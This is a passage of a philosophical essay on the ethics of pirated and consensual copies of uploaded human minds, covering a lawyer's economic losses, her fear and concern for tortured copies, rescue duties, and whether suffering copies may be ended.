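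Bostrom and Shulman think related AIs might share some rights, including rights in intellectual property. A pirated copy could then use a method that the original invented before being copied in its own work, since the copy also remembers inventing it, but it would need agreement from the other related AIs to publish the method.

### The copy's need to earn

Mara's complaint about lost work is against whoever copied her and sold the copy's labour. She would find it much harder to justify a complaint against a copy that escapes and works for itself. The copy needs 20 a day to keep running, and it didn't choose to be a contract lawyer in a market that already had one exactly like it. Its skill is now its own, so it competes with Mara much as any newly qualified lawyer would.

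If the original borrowed the 200,000 for her training, she still has to repay 200 a day, while the copy has no debt and can afford to charge 20. She might think this competition unfair, but it would also be unfair to give the copy her debts without her savings or job. If pirated copies had cut her price to 20 after 400 days, the copier should pay the 120,000 she can no longer recover.

The copy still has the duties of any honest competitor. It may not pose as Mara, and it shouldn't use what her clients told her in confidence to win their business. Suppose it could earn 65 a day by approaching her regular clients or 60 by working in another town. Moving would be considerate, but it doesn't seem obligatory.

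Clients who hire an independent copy do nothing wrong either, but a client who knowingly rents pirated copies from the intruder does, because he rewards the theft and helps keep the copies in forced labour.

### Copies that other minds agreed to

If Ines agrees to be copied 1,000 times, and the copies share the cost of training like Mara's, the price of a day's legal work falls to 20.20. Mara then loses 199.80 a day, almost as much as the 200 she would lose if pirates brought the price down to 20. But Ines has used only her own mind, and each copy remembers agreeing to be copied. Mara has no more of a complaint against them than against the winner of a competitive examination. So the loss of income alone can't be what wrongs her when someone pirates her mind.

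Lawful copying also limits how much compensation a pirate owes. Suppose pirated copies of Mara cut the price of her work from 220 to 20 a day on the first of her 1,000 days, and Ines's copies would have cut it to 20.20 after 100 days anyway. The piracy costs Mara 200 a day for 100 days and 0.20 a day for the other 900, a total of 20,180. If a court awarded her 200 a day for all 1,000 days, or 200,000, the pirate would also be paying for losses that Ines would have caused lawfully.

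Some consensual copying is unfair to competitors. Suppose the law sets a minimum wage of 100 a day, and Ines secretly runs copies that work for 21. Hanson told io9 that the higher a minimum wage rises above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies. If Mara obeys the law and loses clients to Ines, she has a complaint, but every other law-abiding lawyer shares it. It is also less serious than her complaint against a pirate, because Ines took nothing from Mara's mind.

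Consent may not be enough to protect the copies either. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. This would mainly wrong the copies, though a law against such copying might also raise Mara's pay.

A lawyer may need help if her pay falls by nine tenths, even if nobody has wronged her. Hanson advises people to prepare by exchanging part of their future wages for other investments, which could gain value as copying makes the economy grow. He would rather governments tax uploads and copies than ban them, and give the money to people who still lose out. A tax of 1 a day on each of Ines's 1,000 copies would raise enough to pay the 99 other lawyers about 10 a day each. But Hanson notes that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor to help the relatively rich. In this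 example, copies that earn barely enough to keep running would be supporting Mara, who has 300,000 in the bank.

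## Concern for what happens to the copies

If Mara learned that a pirate was running copies of her, she might worry more about the copies than about her lost fees. The copies would be the main victims of the mass enslavement that Hanson feared, and they could suffer a great deal in a short time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computer, so a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about five and a half years of forced labour in a weekend.

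Mara might be afraid for the copies as she would be for herself, worry about them as she would about a sister, or pity them as she would anyone in their position. To find out which, she could imagine that the pirate had stolen Ines's file instead. If she would be just as upset, her concern is the kind she would have for anyone. If she minds more about her own copies, they may be like family to her. She is concerned for herself only if she dreads their pain as something she will feel, and whether that makes sense depends on when she hears about it.

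### Fear before the copying

Suppose the police warn Mara on Thursday that someone will copy her on Friday night and torture the copy on Saturday, and that they can't stop him. If Parfit's argument about division is right, her relation to the copy will contain everything that matters in survival. She then has as much reason to dread the copy's Saturday as to look forward to her own.

Parfit describes a milder case, in which he can divide his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam so that each half can try a different calculation. Neither half is aware of the other's thoughts during that time. If he knew beforehand that one half would feel a painful cramp, he would have reason to dread it, even though the other half would never feel it. But Parfit's two halves soon reunite, and he then remembers both calculations. Mara will never remember the copy's Saturday, so she has a weaker reason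 to fear it.

*The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) tests such fears by telling one story in two ways. In the first version, a machine gives two people, A and B, each other's memories and character. Beforehand, they learn that one of the two bodies will later receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and each chooses, on selfish grounds, which body should get the money. It seems wise for A to choose B's body, because the person there will remember being A. In the second version, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first replace your memories with somebody else's. This isn't reassuring, yet the same thing happens to A in the first version, and the second just doesn't mention B. Williams couldn't tell which choice would be wise, though he suspected that the first version is appealing partly because the experimenter has arranged it so neatly.

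Williams's second version suggests that people can reasonably fear pain even if they will have lost their memories and character by the time it comes. It leaves open whether sharing memories and character with a future person is enough to make fearing that person's pain reasonable. Mara's copy will have all of her memories and character but none of her hardware, so someone could accept Williams's second version and still agree with Parfit that Mara should fear the copy's pain. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) revisits Williams's argument to challenge the belief that self-interested concern requires physical continuity.

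Williams also considers a machine that copies B's memories into A and leaves B as he was. He says the person who wakes in A's body can't be B, because there is still "an undisputed B". Mara is in B's position, which suggests whoever is in pain on Saturday will not be her. But Parfit's argument doesn't require the copy to be Mara, only to continue her.

How frightened she is may depend on how the police describe what will happen. They could tell her that she will go to work on Saturday as usual while a copy suffers somewhere else, or that she will wake up both in a cell and at home. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) examines a similar effect that Williams noticed. People tend to identify with the body when they imagine his thought experiment from the inside, and with the memories when they imagine it from the outside.

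A court couldn't settle the matter by ruling that the copy is somebody else. Williams thinks lawyers can sensibly make such decisions about property, but that it would be absurd for a person's fear of pain to depend on them. He is also baffled by the claim that there is no answer to whether the person in pain will be you, because you can't expect to be only ambiguously in pain. Parfit would reply that Mara doesn't need an answer. Somebody will remember Thursday's dread as her own and then feel the pain she was dreading, and this seems enough to make the fear reasonable.

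If so, Mara has reason to fear undergoing the torture herself only until she is copied. Suppose the thief copies her on Friday but puts off the torture for a year. On Saturday morning the pain is still to come, but it no longer lies ahead of the woman who wakes up at home. She may be relieved, and perhaps a little ashamed of it, since the copy will remember the same Thursday and will still be tortured. In a place where thieves are common, her reason for fear would never really go away, because somebody could copy her again the next night.

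### Concern afterwards

Once the two minds have separated, Mara's concern about the copy's pain can't be fear for herself, but it might still be self-interested in a broader sense. Feinberg distinguishes two ways in which one person can have an interest in how another fares. In the first, the other's welfare is useful to that person. A gambler who has bet $50,000 that a sick man will recover has a stake in his health, and may nurse him as devotedly as a saint would. Mara has this kind of interest if she wants the copies freed so that their captors can't question them about her secrets.

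In the second, a person cares about someone so strongly and steadily, for their own sake, that their good becomes part of her own. Feinberg thinks it obvious that anyone who maims a child also harms the child's loving parent. By contrast, he thinks a passer-by who sees a hit-and-run driver injure a stranger may be very unhappy, but her own interests are largely unaffected.

When Mara first hears of a copy she has never met, it is hard to say whether she has the settled attachment that Feinberg has in mind. She may be horrified without having it. If she then spends two years looking for the copy, its rescue will probably have become one of her main aims, and any further injury to it will harm her too. But if the copy is hopelessly out of reach, she may never acquire such a stake, because Feinberg's test requires a reasonable hope of success. The copy's suffering would then harm her less than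 if she had some chance of helping. A parent whose kidnapped child is beyond rescue is different, because the parent had a stake in the child before the kidnapping.

Some originals would care about what happens to their copies from the start. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal, while others might fight constantly. An original from a loyal family may think of each new copy as family even before they have communicated.

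This concern can be self-interested without being selfish. On Feinberg's account, a parent who spends all her savings on her child's treatment promotes her own interests, because the child's recovery is one of them, yet she may be entirely unselfish. Mara's concern for a copy can be self-interested in the same way, but it is quite different from Thursday's dread because she now wants somebody else's pain to stop.

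### Whether her distress is a wrong of its own

The pirate wrongs the copies when he tortures them. One way to tell whether he also wrongs Mara is to ask whose permission would make a difference. Sandy Steel's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists the marks of a right identified by the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell. One is that the holder of the right can waive the corresponding duty. Mara could let someone copy her, but she couldn't release that person from the duty not to torture the copy, so that duty seems to be owed to the copy alone.

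Most philosophers would conclude that the torture doesn't wrong Mara, however much it upsets her. Cornell disagrees. In an earlier review for Jotwell, Scott Hershovitz describes one of Cornell's examples, an American case in which a father sued his daughter's physical therapist. The father claimed that the therapist's careless use of hypnosis had given his daughter false memories, which led her to accuse him of sexual abuse. The court dismissed the claim because the therapist owed duties of treatment only to the patient. Cornell accepts that the therapist didn't violate any of the father's rights, but thinks the therapist wronged him anyway. It would make sense for the father to resent what the therapist had done to him and to want an apology.

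Hershovitz doubts this because the effects of a wrong can spread indefinitely. He imagines a therapist who improperly mentions an earlier patient's abuse. This gets a man's daughter thinking, and she later makes a false accusation. Her father, driving carefully on his way to see a lawyer about it, hits a child who has run into the road. It would be unfair for the child's parents to blame the therapist. Mara's distress is much less remote, since anyone who enslaves copies of a living person can foresee that the news will distress that person. The objection would be stronger if Mara's employer complained that she was too upset to work.

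But Mara may not need Cornell's theory. The pirate made his victims from her state without her consent. If she has a right to decide who uses her mind, he violated it, and her distress is part of the damage, as her lost income was. Mara would have no such complaint if an employer enslaved a copy of Ines, even if the news kept Mara awake for weeks. Ines could complain if she had agreed to be copied on condition that the copy could leave, because the employer would have broken his agreement with her.

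Someone could also torture a copy to hurt Mara. If a former client with a grudge does this and sends her a recording, he wrongs her separately, because he means to upset her.

An original's concern for her copies affects how much she can claim. If she is too distressed to work for 20 days at 220 a day, she loses 4,400, while an original who cares less might lose nothing. But neither her right over her own mind nor the copies' own claims depend on her affection for them. If courts set a thief's punishment by the original's distress, thieves would do best to steal minds that didn't care about their copies, and nobody would look for those copies.

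### Guilt, search and rescue

Mara has no reason to feel guilty if she took reasonable care of her file, but she might feel a sort of regret that an onlooker wouldn't. Steel describes a roofer who does faultless work and promises that the roof will last twenty years. It fails after ten because of an undetectable flaw in the timber. Steel thinks the roofer has no reason to feel guilty, but has a special reason for regret because of the promise. Mara made no promise about the copies, but the pirate wanted them for skills that she spent years acquiring.

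Guilt would be more appropriate if she had left the file on an unlocked drive. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that emulations are extremely vulnerable because they can get what they need only from whoever controls their hardware, and that person may be free to withhold it. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that gives a man named Balthasar complete control over the child's mind and life. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept the offer in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where nearly everyone is cruel. By similar reasoning, a mind that makes a backup ought to consider who might run it, and should protect the file for its own sake and for the sake of any future copy.

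Chomanski concludes that protecting such minds is mainly a job for institutions, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services. If such a service exists, it should lead the search, and the pirate should pay for it. But Mara can help in ways investigators can't. She might recognize her own drafting habits in contracts that a suspicious firm is selling, or guess where a captive copy would hide a plea for help. An afternoon of this work is little to ask of her, but she doesn't have to spend her 300,000 on a search that will probably fail.

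It is less clear that the original owes the copies more than anyone else in a position to help them would. Parents have special obligations to their children, but she neither chose to create the copies nor brought them up. They are more like twins she never knew she had. She has stronger reasons to help if, before she was copied, she resolved to look for any stolen copy of herself. People are normally free to drop a private resolution, but each copy remembers making this one and may be counting on her to keep it.

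Rescuers shouldn't share Mara's preference for her own copies. If they can raid only one of two buildings, and one holds ten copies of Mara while the other holds twelve copies of Ines, they should ordinarily rescue the twelve. Feinberg says it is selfish to wrongly benefit loved ones at other people's expense, and Mara would be selfish in this way if she used her influence to get the rescuers to choose her copies instead.

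### Whether she may have a suffering copy ended

If rescuers can reach the machine running a copy in constant pain, they can pause the copy, save its state and restart it somewhere safe. It would feel no pain while paused. This would usually be better than stopping it for good, though Mara might think the copy would be better off if somebody did that. In the interview with Live Science, Sandberg said that a suffering emulation is as bad as a suffering human, but also that researchers may be ethically forbidden to shut down emulations with brain damage and may have a duty to look after them.

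Once the copy is safe, it can decide for itself whether to go on existing. Hanson forecasts that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, but each has that right only over its own life. He also expects that they won't regard the end of a copy after a short task as death, because they will see the copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. That attitude suits a copy that agreed to the arrangement and has run for an hour. But a copy that has survived five years in captivity has memories that nobody else has, and Mara can't decide on its behalf that they aren't worth keeping.

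The hardest case is when rescuers can shut the copy down remotely but can't save its state or ask what it wants. Mara's opinion is useful evidence of what it would want, since the copy began with her values. An instruction she wrote before the theft would be better evidence, because the copy remembers writing it too. Neither would be conclusive, because years of captivity can change what a person wants. Mara should also be careful not to recommend ending the copy just to relieve her own distress at thinking about it.

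The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, is a useful thought experiment about an original who can't protect his copies. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain, that of a volunteer called Miguel Acevedo. Researchers first copy the scan with his permission. Others later copy it without asking, and courts decide that he has no right to stop them. Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew how people would treat uploads, so each copy wakes up cheerful and willing to help, and its users lie to it about the date to keep it that way. Acevedo had none of the dread Mara felt on Thursday, although by Parfit's reasoning he had far more cause for it.

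Acevedo eventually wants every copy deleted. He can reasonably demand this for the stored scan, since destroying it would end nobody's life and prevent new copies from waking into the same work. He has less authority over the copies already running. A copy on its first day knows nothing of what he has learned since the scan and might be horrified by his request, but it might agree with him after a month of forced labour. Somebody should free the copies and tell them what year it is before asking whether they want to keep running.
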